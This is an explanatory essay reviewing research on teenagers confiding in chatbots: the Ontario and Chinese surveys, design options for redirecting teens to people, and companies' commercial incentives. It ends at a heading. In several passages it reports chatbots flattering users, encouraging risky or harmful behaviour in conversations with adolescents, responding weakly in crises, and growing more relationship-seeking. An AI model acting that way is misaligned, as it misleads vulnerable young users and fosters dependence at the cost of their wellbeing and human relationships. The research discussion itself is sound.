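Surveys in Canada and the United States have found that teenagers who confide in chatbots have worse mental health, on average, than teenagers who don't. The last claim in Arizona State's argument is that confiding in a chatbot is one of the causes. But unhappy teenagers also have more reason to look for something to confide in, so the surveys would have found the same pattern even if chatbots did no harm.

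### Forty thousand students in Ontario

Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and three colleagues surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) at four Ontario school boards between May 2025 and March 2026, and published the results in *JAMA Pediatrics*. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 8,408 of them (21%) had turned to a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships with friends, family or others, which is very close to the behaviour Ha worries about.

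Of those students, 57.7% met the researchers' criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest. They were also lonelier and felt less valued by other people. The criteria are a cut-off score on a questionnaire, not a diagnosis. About 35% of all the students scored above it, so it probably includes many who were having a bad year but weren't ill.

Before any adjustment, serious problems were 98% more common among students who confided in AI. The difference shrank to 26% after the researchers accounted for demographics, loneliness, whether students felt they mattered to others, and use of AI for school.

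It isn't clear that the researchers should have adjusted for loneliness. If lonely teenagers are more distressed and also more likely to use ChatGPT, the adjustment is necessary, because loneliness could explain the link between chatbot use and distress. But if a chatbot replaces a girl's friends and she becomes lonely and then depressed as a result, adjusting for loneliness hides part of the harm that the Arizona State authors predict. The same applies to mattering. The 26% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of chatbots' effect.

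Students who used AI more for schoolwork also had more emotional problems, a pattern that Medical Dialogues, a medical news site, describes as a "moderate dose-response relationship". Asking for help with schoolwork isn't confiding, so this result suggests that heavy AI users differ from other students in ways that have little to do with confiding, such as struggling at school. It would also fit the Arizona State teenagers' example of asking a chatbot for homework help when they might have messaged a classmate.

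Studies of older people have had different results. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which young adults who used AI for learning and exploration were less depressed, anxious and lonely, while those who used it for emotional support were more depressed and anxious. A 20-year-old exploring a subject out of interest may have little in common with a 12-year-old who can't do their homework alone.

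In the Ontario sample, the connection between confiding in AI and emotional problems was weaker among gender-diverse students than among boys. Perhaps chatbots serve those students better, but the ratio between users and non-users also can't rise as far in a group where problems are already common. If, hypothetically, 60% of non-users in a group had serious problems, the rate among users could be at most 1.67 times as high, because it can't exceed 100%. The connection also didn't differ significantly between school levels, which doesn't support the idea that teenagers are at more risk than younger children but doesn't rule it out.

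### The same table, read the other way

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct roughly how many students were in each group.

| | Serious emotional problems | No serious emotional problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used AI for feelings or personal advice | 4,850 | 3,560 | 8,408 |
| Had not | 9,160 | 22,200 | 31,353 |
| All | 14,010 | 25,760 | 39,761 |

The table can't show whether using a chatbot causes serious problems or distress leads students to chatbots, because its four numbers would be the same either way. The published result compares the rows, where 57.7% of users and 29.2% of non-users had serious problems. That could suggest that using a chatbot doubles the risk. But the columns show that 35% of the troubled students (4,850 of 14,010) had confided in a chatbot, compared with 14% of the others, which could equally suggest that distress leads students to chatbots.

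Something else could also cause both. Epidemiologists have a formula for how strong such a hidden factor would need to be. To explain away a ratio R completely, its own ratios with chatbot use and with emotional problems would both have to be at least

R + √(R × (R − 1))

if they were equally strong. For the adjusted ratio of 1.26, this comes to about 1.83. Some events in teenagers' lives have much larger effects than that on one side of the equation. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *One in four teens turn to AI chatbots for mental health support*, a survey in England and Wales, more than half of the teenagers involved in serious violence had self-harmed or thought about ending their life in the past year, compared with 12% of those with no experience of violence. Serious violence is probably too rare to account for the Ontario result alone, but bullying, a break-up or a parent's illness could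 work in the same way, provided that they also make teenagers much more likely to consult a chatbot.

According to the University of Ottawa, Bonnesen sees a student's emotional use of AI as a possible sign that the student lacks company and help from other people, and doesn't blame AI itself. This is useful to a school counsellor, who needs to identify struggling students first and can look into the cause later.

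An American survey has the same limits. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, surveyed more than 5,500 students at 21 schools and school districts between October 2025 and April 2026. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that students who used AI when in emotional distress had worse well-being and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, said the data can't show which came first. Some students may well have had suicidal thoughts or made attempts before they ever used a chatbot. The comparison is also uneven, because all the students in this group had been distressed, while the others may not have been.

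### Which came first?

Surveying the same teenagers more than once can help researchers work out whether distress leads to AI use, AI use leads to distress, or both. They can test whether distress at the first survey predicts more AI use at the second among teenagers who started with similar AI use, and whether AI use at the first predicts more distress at the second among those who started with similar distress.

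Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?*, surveyed 3,843 Chinese students, whose average age was 13, in the spring of 2022 and again that autumn. Students who were more depressed (β = 0.104) or more anxious (β = 0.078) in spring tended to be more dependent on AI by autumn. Dependence on AI in spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in autumn (β = 0.018 for both).

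This study was fairly large, so its lack of a statistically significant result is less likely to be due only to a small sample. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.045 for the effect of dependence on later depression. Even the top of that range is a small effect by the benchmarks Huang and colleagues used, so a large effect over half a year looks unlikely.

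The questionnaire defined AI broadly enough to include voice assistants such as Siri and even service robots, so the students weren't necessarily answering about chatbots. It also named ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, months after the first survey, so either the wording or the date given for that survey must be wrong. If the dates are right, few of these children can have depended on anything like a present-day chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* nevertheless says the study is about dependence on chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

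Huang and colleagues measured dependence on AI, which is different from confiding in it. They adapted their five questions from scales for smartphone addiction, and in one they asked whether students felt "anxious and upset" when they couldn't use AI. An anxious child is more likely to agree for reasons that have little to do with AI. Scales like this already partly measure distress, which is a reason to be wary of the many surveys that link "problematic" AI use with anxiety and depression.

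The study found that depressed students were more inclined by autumn to use AI to escape from their problems or to avoid being alone, and that students with those motives in spring became more dependent on it. It found no such pattern for using AI for entertainment or information. Danish high-school students in a study by Herbener and Damholdt, summarised in the scoping review, similarly said that bad moods, loneliness and the need to tell somebody about themselves led them to chatbots for support.

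Evidence on today's chatbots is only starting to arrive. Maheux, the University of North Carolina psychologist who analysed the Aura records, told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data from a forthcoming study of middle-school students in one state suggest the connection may run in both directions. Troubled children may seek out AI, and the AI may make their troubles worse. That would be the first good evidence of the harm the Arizona State authors predict, but the study's details, which matter a great deal, weren't yet public. It needn't contradict the Chinese result, since depending on an AI companion in 2026 is very different from depending on Siri in 2022.

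Few other studies help answer this question. In September 2026, Nagata and colleagues called longitudinal evidence on adolescents' mood and anxiety "especially limited" and cited only the study by Huang and colleagues. The University of North Carolina review that Hopelab commissioned found 82 peer-reviewed studies of adolescents and AI published from 2020 to 2025. At most a dozen were about mental health, and none examined effects on the developing brain.

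Relationships have had even less attention in policy documents. *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) reports that only 5.26% of the material in a review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports dealt with how AI affects the way relationships and attachments form. If that is a share of documents, it would be two out of 38.

Even a good six-month study could miss the harm the Arizona State authors expect, because it would come through skills a teenager failed to learn and might take years to appear. The long-term research on friendship linked behaviour at 13 to depression at 21. None of the studies above measured relationship skills. A boy who stops having difficult conversations at 14 could feel well at 15, perhaps better than before, because he has fewer arguments.

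### Teenagers with few other people to ask

The argument for chatbots is strongest for teenagers who would otherwise confide in no one, who may include some of the rural, disabled and LGBTQIA+ teenagers whom the Arizona State authors mention. The Washington Times (2026), citing the journal article on RAND's survey, reports that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services.

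Surveys show that some of these groups use chatbots more. In Ontario, gender-diverse students were more likely than boys to have sought emotional support from AI, and racialised students were more likely than white students. In a survey of 2,020 University of Bath students, those with a declared disability were more likely to use AI for mental health support. According to the university's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), a quarter of all respondents had done so in the previous six months, as had more than a third of those with very low well-being. These figures don't show whether the groups use chatbots more because chatbots help or because they have no other support.

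A survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England suggests that few teenagers use chatbots in place of other support. Only 2.7% of the students, about 650, used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of them were also getting help from friends, family or professional services (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people (Sandle, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*).

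So the typical user in that survey had other support. But around two-thirds still wanted more, and a teenager who talks to a friend about school may take their most painful problem to a chatbot. It would also be a mistake to rely on the 2.7% figure, because the Youth Endowment Fund found that 25% of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had used chatbots for mental health advice and support, nearly ten times the share. The gap may come from how the questions were worded. Growth in use is unlikely to explain it, since the survey with the higher figure came out a year earlier.

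The two surveys also give different impressions of who the users are. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, teenagers who weren't getting professional help in person were disproportionately likely to use online support, according to NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025). RAND found widespread use even among young people already receiving care. Some teenagers probably use chatbots alongside professional help and others instead of it, so an average over both groups is of little use for understanding either.

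For a teenager with nobody to talk to, the fair comparison is between using a chatbot and keeping the problem secret. A study would have to offer a chatbot to some isolated teenagers but not others, and see who was better off months later. It should also check who had since told a person. A gay 15-year-old who practises coming out with a chatbot may find it easier to tell a cousin, or may feel that telling the chatbot was enough.

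### What users say about the advice

Young people mostly think chatbots help them. In RAND's survey, nearly 92% of those who had sought advice from chatbots when upset found it helpful. Myers, Kouros and colleagues surveyed 2,458 students aged 11 to 18 at eight schools in late 2025 for *Adolescents' Use of AI Chatbots for Social, Emotional and Mental Health Support* (2026). Of these students, 65% believed AI had helped them or a friend, and another 9% reported harmful experiences. Students in grades 6 to 8 used chatbots for social and emotional support more often than older students and viewed them more favorably as a wellness tool.

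These ratings deserve some weight. Teenagers know whether they felt less alone late at night, and that relief is worth having even if nothing else changes. They are less able to judge whether the advice improved their lives.

People look for help when they feel worst, which makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot helped. A boy who asks one what to do on the night of a break-up will probably feel a little better by the weekend whatever the answer, and he may credit the chatbot. Flattery also raises ratings. The medical news site AJMC (2026) suggests that the 92% may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to affirm their users, and adults in the Stanford experiments rated validating replies more highly. Figures for regular use also largely leave out users who got a bad answer the first time and never went back.

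Young people who are struggling more seem less enthusiastic about using chatbots for support. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 12% of young people with mental health struggles used generative AI for support, with mixed reactions. It is based on interviews with 1,340 people aged 13 to 24. In the headline of MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*, one user complains, "It just tells me what I want to hear."

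Randomised trials could separate the effect of a chatbot's advice from changes that would have happened over time anyway. Companies and universities are building mental health apps that could be tested this way. Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser (2026), in *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps*, searched four databases in November 2025 for studies of apps with built-in generative AI that included people aged 11 to 24. They did the review because there was "limited insight" into what the technology could add.

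A favourable trial of such an app would provide little evidence about ChatGPT. Nagata and colleagues note that therapeutic AI tools usually operate under tight control, with clinicians involved in the design, and that research on adolescents has concentrated on tools for screening, prediction and treatment. Far less of it concerns the consumer chatbots that teenagers open on their own. Researchers running a trial also choose the participants, remind them to take part and end the trial after a few weeks. A teenager alone with a general-purpose chatbot has none of those protections. A good trial could still show that a machine is able to help, which would count against any blanket claim that confiding in AI is bad for young people.

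### When a teenager is in danger

An average can hide the cases that matter most. If a chatbot made 99 unhappy teenagers slightly happier and encouraged the hundredth to harm himself, a survey would still show that average mood had improved.

Nagata and colleagues cite findings that raise concerns about how publicly available AI systems assess risk and respond to crises. They also cite several studies that documented chatbots encouraging risky, antisocial or otherwise harmful behaviour, including in conversations with adolescents. Tests of this kind show that a model can fail, but they rarely measure how often real teenagers encounter such failures or what they do afterwards.

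The results also go out of date, because a single release can change a model's behavior substantially. In Anthropic's test of relationship advice, one version of Claude flattered users about half as often as the version before it. A failure in a 2024 or 2025 model is therefore a reason to test the current model, but it isn't much evidence of how the current model behaves. Improved scores also call for caution, because a model may handle an explicit mention of suicide well but miss hints spread over a long conversation.

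The Ontario figures make these tests more important, whether confiding in AI causes emotional problems or results from them. More than half of the students who took their feelings to AI were above the cut-off for serious emotional problems, so a company would be wrong to assume that most teenagers who confide in its chatbot are content and have only minor troubles.

Psychosis is the most alarming possible harm and one of the least measured. Nagata and colleagues describe a review of documented cases that proposes AI might set off new symptoms in someone who uses it intensely, strengthen symptoms that were already developing, help build a delusion over many exchanges, or become the subject of the delusion. In a survey of 1,003 young adults, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. Case reports can show that a problem deserves attention, but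 not how common it is. The survey, like the Ontario one, can't separate cause from effect, since someone who is becoming paranoid may talk to a chatbot all night because they no longer trust anyone else.

### Lessons from the argument over social media

Researchers spent years arguing about whether social media harms teenagers, often using surveys like those above. In a paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, which later published the Arizona State article, Karen Mansfield, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute urged AI researchers not to repeat the problems of that research. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact* summarises the problems they saw: findings were inconsistent, few studies followed people over time or could establish cause, and people often treated social media as a single,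 isolated cause of poor mental health, although teenagers use it in many ways and circumstances.

They want studies that use causal designs, focus on the most relevant uses and outcomes, and don't assume from the start that AI is a problem. By that standard, a survey that compares "AI users" with everyone else is nearly worthless, because it groups a girl who uses AI to check her algebra with one who has an AI boyfriend. The Ontario researchers did better by separating emotional use from schoolwork. The Arizona State article partly meets the standard. It names a specific behaviour and a specific thing that teenagers might fail to learn, but it describes the possible harms in much more detail than the possible gains.

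A recent study of social media shows the value of following teenagers over several years. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes the research, which tracked more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. Addiction-like social media habits and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety. A study that combined depression and anxiety into one score, or grouped boys and girls of all ages together, might have found only a faint effect and missed which symptoms and teenagers it involved.

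That evidence arrived long after most teenagers had joined social media, and Mansfield and Przybylski don't recommend waiting for similar evidence on AI. Przybylski wants a framework that holds technology companies accountable in a "proactive, incremental" way while the research continues. Without one, he warns, people could feel as helpless about AI in ten years as they do about smartphones now.

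### What Ha's 18-month study could show

Ha's team may fill part of the gap. Its study, funded by the US National Institute of Mental Health, is following 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months and using data from their phones. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that Maheux has called for this combination of recorded behaviour and young people's own accounts.

The design's greatest advantage is that it includes both partners in a couple. Most studies of chatbots collect only one person's account. A girl may say that she and her boyfriend resolved a quarrel, while he remembers that she stopped answering him. With both accounts, Ha could find out whether a teenager who took a quarrel to a chatbot still talked to their partner afterwards, and how that went, which the anecdotes in the *Lancet* article leave open.

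Repeated measurement also allows Ha to compare each teenager with themselves. Suppose a boy consults a chatbot after some quarrels but not others. His temperament, parents and school are the same in both cases, so they can't explain different outcomes. But the comparison can't rule out the effect of differences between the quarrels. If he asks a chatbot only after the worst ones, chatbot use will seem to lead to break-ups and low moods even if the advice was good.

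The phone data included what young people typed into AI apps but not what the apps replied, so Maheux and colleagues couldn't tell whether the apps gave flattery or good advice. They counted only apps whose main purpose was generative AI, which left out chatbots inside other apps. Nearly 99% of their participants used Apple devices.

A sample of 300 is small for detecting subtle effects. By the usual calculation, researchers need about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, about the size of the link from depression to later AI dependence in the Chinese study. With 300 people, the correlation must be at least 0.16 for them to have the same chance. Frequent measurements improve the odds, but break-ups and dropouts reduce them. Because every participant has a partner, the study will also provide little evidence about isolated teenagers, whom a chatbot might help or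 harm most.

Without random assignment, Ha can show that chatbot use comes before a change in mood or in a relationship, and can rule out some other explanations, but can't show that chatbot use caused the change. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 adults who regularly used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either one day or 14. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely (β = −0.10) and spent more time with other people in person. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers, and most had used AI mainly for productivity, not company. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

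Researchers could run a similar experiment with teenagers who use chatbots for everyday personal advice, leaving out anyone at risk who relies on one for support. Two weeks would be enough to see whether the teenagers discussed more of their quarrels with the people involved. Researchers would have to follow them for much longer to learn whether the experiment affected their mental health.

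## Can a chatbot be designed to send teenagers back to people?

The Arizona State authors think a chatbot can be designed to do this. ASU News doesn't name any specific features, though, so anyone building such a chatbot would have to work out the details.

Take the 15-year-old boy who skipped his girlfriend's football match, told her only afterwards and asked a chatbot which of them was right. A redirecting reply might read:

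> You said you'd be there and you weren't, so it makes sense that she's upset, even if you needed an evening with your friend. I'm a chatbot and I only have your side, so I can't tell you what it was like for her. When did you know you weren't going? She'll probably want to hear that from you. You could start with "I said I'd come, I didn't, and I should have told you", then ask how it was for her and let her finish. If you want to practise once, you can type what you'd say and I'll guess how she might answer. Then you could call her tonight. If you're scared of how she'll react, you can tell me before you call.

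This is long for a phone screen, and a real chatbot would do better to start by asking when he knew. But it shows most of the choices a designer has to make. The chatbot is friendly without claiming to be the boy's friend, treats his account as incomplete, suggests a particular person to talk to and offers a rehearsal with a definite end. The company would also have to decide how long he can keep chatting, what the chatbot remembers next week and what to do if he turns out to be in danger.

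### Like a friend or plainly a machine?

Researchers have tested one of these choices, the wording, on young adolescents. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment with 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read, in random order, two conversations between a chatbot and a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them similar in length (175 and 179 words).

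In one conversation, the chatbot used a relational style. It sounded like a friend, expressing feelings in the first person and making promises such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it used a transparent style, stating that AI doesn't experience feelings and referring to what "many students" go through. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group, and both conversations ended with the student planning to try the next day. A chatbot with either style can therefore encourage a teenager to talk to other people.

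Among the adolescents, 66.8% preferred the relational chatbot, 13.8% preferred the transparent one and 19.4% liked both equally. These percentages exclude 27 adolescents who wanted to chat with neither and four who weren't sure. When they are included, about 60% preferred the relational chatbot, 12% preferred the transparent one and 10% wanted neither. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% still preferred the relational chatbot for their child, while 28.8% preferred the transparent one.

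| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Adolescents probably found the friendlier chatbot somewhat more helpful, although Kim and colleagues concluded that they saw the two styles as similarly helpful. Helpfulness was the only measure in the table without a significant difference (p = 0.082), but its gap (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant. The published averages and standard deviations imply that a simple comparison of the helpfulness ratings would also have been significant, so the null result seems to depend on the statistical adjustments. A company that dropped the friend-like wording might therefore make its chatbot somewhat less helpful to teenagers.

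The adolescents who preferred the relational style tended to have a harder time. Their parents rated their family relationships at 46.6, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent style, on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The adolescents themselves reported more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9). Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both styles, but not significantly worse than those of the transparent group. Depressive symptoms, which the parents reported, did not differ significantly. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the transparent style, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, and a one-time survey can't show whether unhappiness leads to the preference.

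The participants read someone else's conversation rather than chatting themselves. A few minutes of reading can't show whether a child would grow attached to the relational chatbot over several months or get tired of hearing that it cares. The transparent chatbot was also stiff, referring to itself as "AI" in the third person, which hardly anyone would choose in a product. A chatbot can be open about being a machine and still write naturally, so adolescents might like a better-written version more.

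Evidence on how the relational style affects users over time comes from adults. Kirk and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment in Britain that varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. According to Neugnot-Cerioli's summary in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), more relational replies led to growing signs of attachment over four weeks, and users came to see the system more as a companion than a tool.

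This doesn't mean a chatbot should keep reminding people that it isn't human. In *Ask the expert*, Higley (2026) interviewed Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University, who co-wrote a commentary on such reminders. Campos-Castillo said that people attached to chatbots generally already know they are talking to a machine, and that the reminder may sadden them or, if they have nobody else, put them at greater risk. Her argument draws on related research, since nobody has shown which reminders work. In the reply to the boy, the chatbot says once that it is a chatbot, to explain why he shouldn't treat its opinion of his girlfriend as a verdict.

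### Seven limits that specialists agreed on

Ha contributed to Neugnot-Cerioli's March 2026 report. Pilyoung Kim did too, so the report's use of the transcript experiment is not an independent endorsement.

The work began with product teams at AI companies, who described the decisions they found hard, such as how human a chatbot should seem. Neugnot-Cerioli then consulted specialists in child development, mental health, children's rights and online safety. At a two-day workshop called the iRAISE Lab, companies, charities and academics worked in small groups. They wrote replies to realistic messages from teenagers, compared their replies and worked out where they agreed. Finally, governments, companies (including OpenAI and Google) and UNICEF discussed the approach at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025.

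The workshop agreed on seven limits for users under 18. An AI system should not:

- be sexual or romantic, even in role-play;
- encourage over-reliance or exclusivity, as in "only I understand you";
- leave any doubt that it isn't human;
- agree so habitually that it discourages self-reflection;
- give anything but cautious answers when it knows little about the situation;
- respond weakly to self-harm and other high-risk subjects, where it should offer a clear route to human help;
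- use tricks that discourage teenagers from leaving.

Participants treated these limits as firm because they saw large possible harms and few benefits that teenagers couldn't get in another way. According to the report, they sought agreement rather than voting, and people who attend a two-day workshop like this are probably more worried than most. Neugnot-Cerioli accepts that the results are expert judgement and don't establish long-term effects, and that young people don't yet have a built-in role in the method.

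Nearly all of the seven limits are prohibitions. Only the one on high-risk subjects requires the chatbot to direct a teenager to a person, so a company could follow all seven even if its chatbot never suggested that the boy call his girlfriend.

The workshop didn't settle how much empathy a chatbot may express, or whether the rules should cover general-purpose chatbots that teenagers use privately. Scope matters because ChatGPT reaches far more young people than any companion app.

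In one exercise, an invented teenager had argued with a best friend who was jealous of other friendships. Two chatbot replies gave almost the same advice, to talk calmly and set a boundary. The cooler reply ended with a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult if the teenager felt stuck. In the warmer one, the chatbot claimed to have been through the same thing "at your age" and asked the teenager to report back so that they could plan the next message together. Participants generally saw the warmer reply as riskier. The groups had meant to keep the advice constant, but the warmer reply left out the trusted adult, so participants may have been reacting partly to whom the teenager would consult next, and not only to tone.

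### Questions, names and rehearsals

A chatbot can question a one-sided account by asking what facts the user left out, and then what the other person would say about them. In the Stanford experiments, adults who received critical replies were more willing to make amends than those who received validating ones, so such questions could have a considerable effect. But a girl whose boyfriend reads her messages may hear "How do you think he felt?" as blame. The chatbot should therefore find out what happened before asking the user to sympathize with the other person, and should stop asking for that person's side if the answers suggest the user is afraid or being controlled.

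A chatbot that asks questions also leaves some of the work to the teenager. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a large field experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4. Students who used an ordinary ChatGPT-style version did worse once they lost access to it, while a version that gave hints reduced the damage. Apologising is different from mathematics, but a boy who has ChatGPT write his apology may likewise be no better at making the next one.

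A chatbot that says "talk to a trusted adult" leaves a teenager to decide who, when and how, which may be what they can't do. In *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, a paper for the American Institute for Boys and Men, Gill proposes small steps such as "text a classmate". *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that AI companions should serve as temporary bridges and actively help users towards human relationships. To suggest a specific person, the chatbot has to know who is in the teenager's life, either by asking or by remembering.

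Rehearsal has better evidence behind it. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes a study in which people practised supporting someone in conversation. Some received feedback from an AI coach on habits such as encouraging the other person to say more and holding back unrequested advice, and they went on to use more empathic strategies. Their later conversations were no longer than before, so they hadn't improved simply by talking more. But the improvement showed up in another practice conversation, and it's unclear how much of it would carry over to a real quarrel.

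Some people have the chatbot write for them instead of rehearsing with it. Reddit users in *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) had ChatGPT write messages for difficult conversations. This may help someone send a message they otherwise wouldn't, but a boy who copies and pastes ChatGPT's replies could leave his girlfriend arguing with the chatbot instead of with him.

A rehearsal with a chatbot needs an end, or it becomes another reason to keep using the chatbot. Gill suggests ending with a plan that the user shares with a friend or mentor.

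### Limits on time and memory

Gill also proposes quiet hours on school nights and caps on late-night use. Caps are easy to build, but they would stop a three-hour role-play without preventing a one-minute question about whether to forgive a friend. They could also shut out a teenager at one in the morning, when nobody else is awake.

In one experiment, adults who gave up AI assistants for two weeks spent more time with people, which offers some support for limits. But Zhao and colleagues found that only 3.2% of the conversations they collected were about relationships and personal reflection, so limiting only emotional conversations might miss much of the effect. The adults in the experiment had also agreed to stop completely for $40 a week, and a cap that still allows a teenager an hour a day may change very little.

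Restricting a chatbot's memory might not stop people from growing closer to it, even though a chatbot that remembers last week's quarrel seems more like somebody who knows you. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 adults discuss their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and a third group's had neither. People felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, but memory made no significant difference to this. In an exploratory analysis, the number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the chatbot that remembered.

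Five days is short, and attachment could be different with a chatbot that shares a year of history with the user. Still, the result suggests that turning off memory wouldn't by itself prevent closeness. Memory is also useful, since a chatbot without it can't ask the boy on Thursday whether he called, or notice that this is the sixth quarrel he has brought to it this month. As a compromise, Gill proposes keeping memory off by default and prompting users to delete intimate conversations.

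### Handing over in a crisis

If the boy wrote that he wanted to die, the chatbot would have to suggest human help at the start of its reply, rather than at the end of a long one. It would also have to offer a contact who is available at that hour and avoid presenting itself as a substitute. It could help him write a first message to a parent or a crisis line, so that he doesn't have to start the conversation unprepared.

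ChatGPT doesn't seem to reliably send users to other people more often when they have more symptoms of depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people above and below a cut-off for depressive symptoms. Those above it brought more mental health and relationship problems to ChatGPT, and did so more at night. ChatGPT's replies in these conversations were more supportive, but there was no robust increase in referrals to professionals. This doesn't show that ChatGPT failed them, because being depressed isn't the same as being in crisis, and some of them may already have had a therapist.

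Using a chatbot in a crisis doesn't always keep people from seeking human help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), many people who had gone to an AI during a mental health crisis reported taking a positive step afterwards, such as turning to peer support. Without a comparison group, it's unclear whether the AI encouraged them or they would have done it anyway. People whose crisis ended badly are also less likely to answer a survey.

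### Does anyone act on the suggestion?

The proposal depends on teenagers contacting a particular person when a chatbot suggests it. No known experiment has tested whether teenagers, or even adults, do this.

The most encouraging evidence is the experiment in which preparing with AI made adults more likely to have a difficult conversation. But unlike a teenager who opens ChatGPT to hear that he was right, those adults had already picked a conversation they needed to have.

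People say they act on chatbots' advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal subject said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot was not instructed to give personal advice. The 16-percentage-point difference is a better guide to the effect than the 75.6%, though it relies on people's own reports. Even for the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

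Luettgau and colleagues found that following a chatbot's advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. If the same holds for teenagers, a chatbot might get a boy to call his girlfriend and leave him no happier. That wouldn't count against the Arizona State proposal, because its aim is to preserve teenagers' practice with other people rather than to cheer them up. But it is a reason to measure what happens in the call.

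Other results are less encouraging. In the five-day study, the conversations were all about other people, with daily topics that included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. Afterwards, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues report that comfort with asking people fell in the memory group and in the group without personal information, but not in the questionnaire group. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the fall. But it suggests that talking to AI about relationships isn't enough to make people keener to consult each other.

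A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of teenagers the same chatbot but have it suggest a person to talk to, and a first sentence to say, only to one group. A week later, they could ask both groups whether they had talked to someone, and ask that person how the conversation went.

### Who would build it?

Even if such a test succeeded, a company might not want the product. Adolescents prefer the relational style, anxious and stressed ones seem to prefer it most, and it increases attachment in adults. Gill argues that companies selling AI companions earn more by keeping their users than by helping them get back to other people. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI*, by Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker in *JAMA Pediatrics*, describes how a company can profit from attachment by putting a chatbot behind a paywall once a child has grown close to it.

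The company doesn't have to intend this. If it tests two versions and keeps the one that users return to more often, it will tend to keep the friendlier, more flattering one. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, adults became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from a sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. Kirk and colleagues analyzed 100 models and found that models became more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025. Commercial pressure could explain that trend, but so could training on ratings from people who liked warmer replies.

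Some companies have more incentive than others to keep teenagers chatting. A company that charges a flat subscription fee pays for the computing behind every message, so it saves money when a boy leaves after three messages, as long as he keeps his subscription. Sending teenagers back to people conflicts more with the business of an app that sells companionship, or one that earns more from advertising the longer people stay.

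A company known for sending children back to their friends might win the trust of parents, who decide which apps many younger teenagers may use. The transcript experiment gives only modest support for this, since most parents preferred the relational chatbot too. Parents also don't see the conversations, so they may never learn which chatbot sends their child back to people.

Regulation has a clearer advantage because it applies to competitors too. A company that acts alone to make its chatbot less absorbing may lose users to a rival, but it loses far fewer if the rival has to do the same. Gill wants companies to prove that AI companions are safe for development before offering them widely, with independent audits. Radesky and colleagues would allow chatbots to build rapport with minors only for a specific purpose, such as tutoring or therapy. Auditors would need something to check under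 such rules, and Neugnot-Cerioli proposes standard scenarios that would let companies and regulators compare chatbots and track changes between versions. But audits could check the wrong thing. A company could satisfy a rule about redirection by adding "consider talking to someone you trust" to every reply, which teenagers would soon stop reading.

### When there is nobody safe to call

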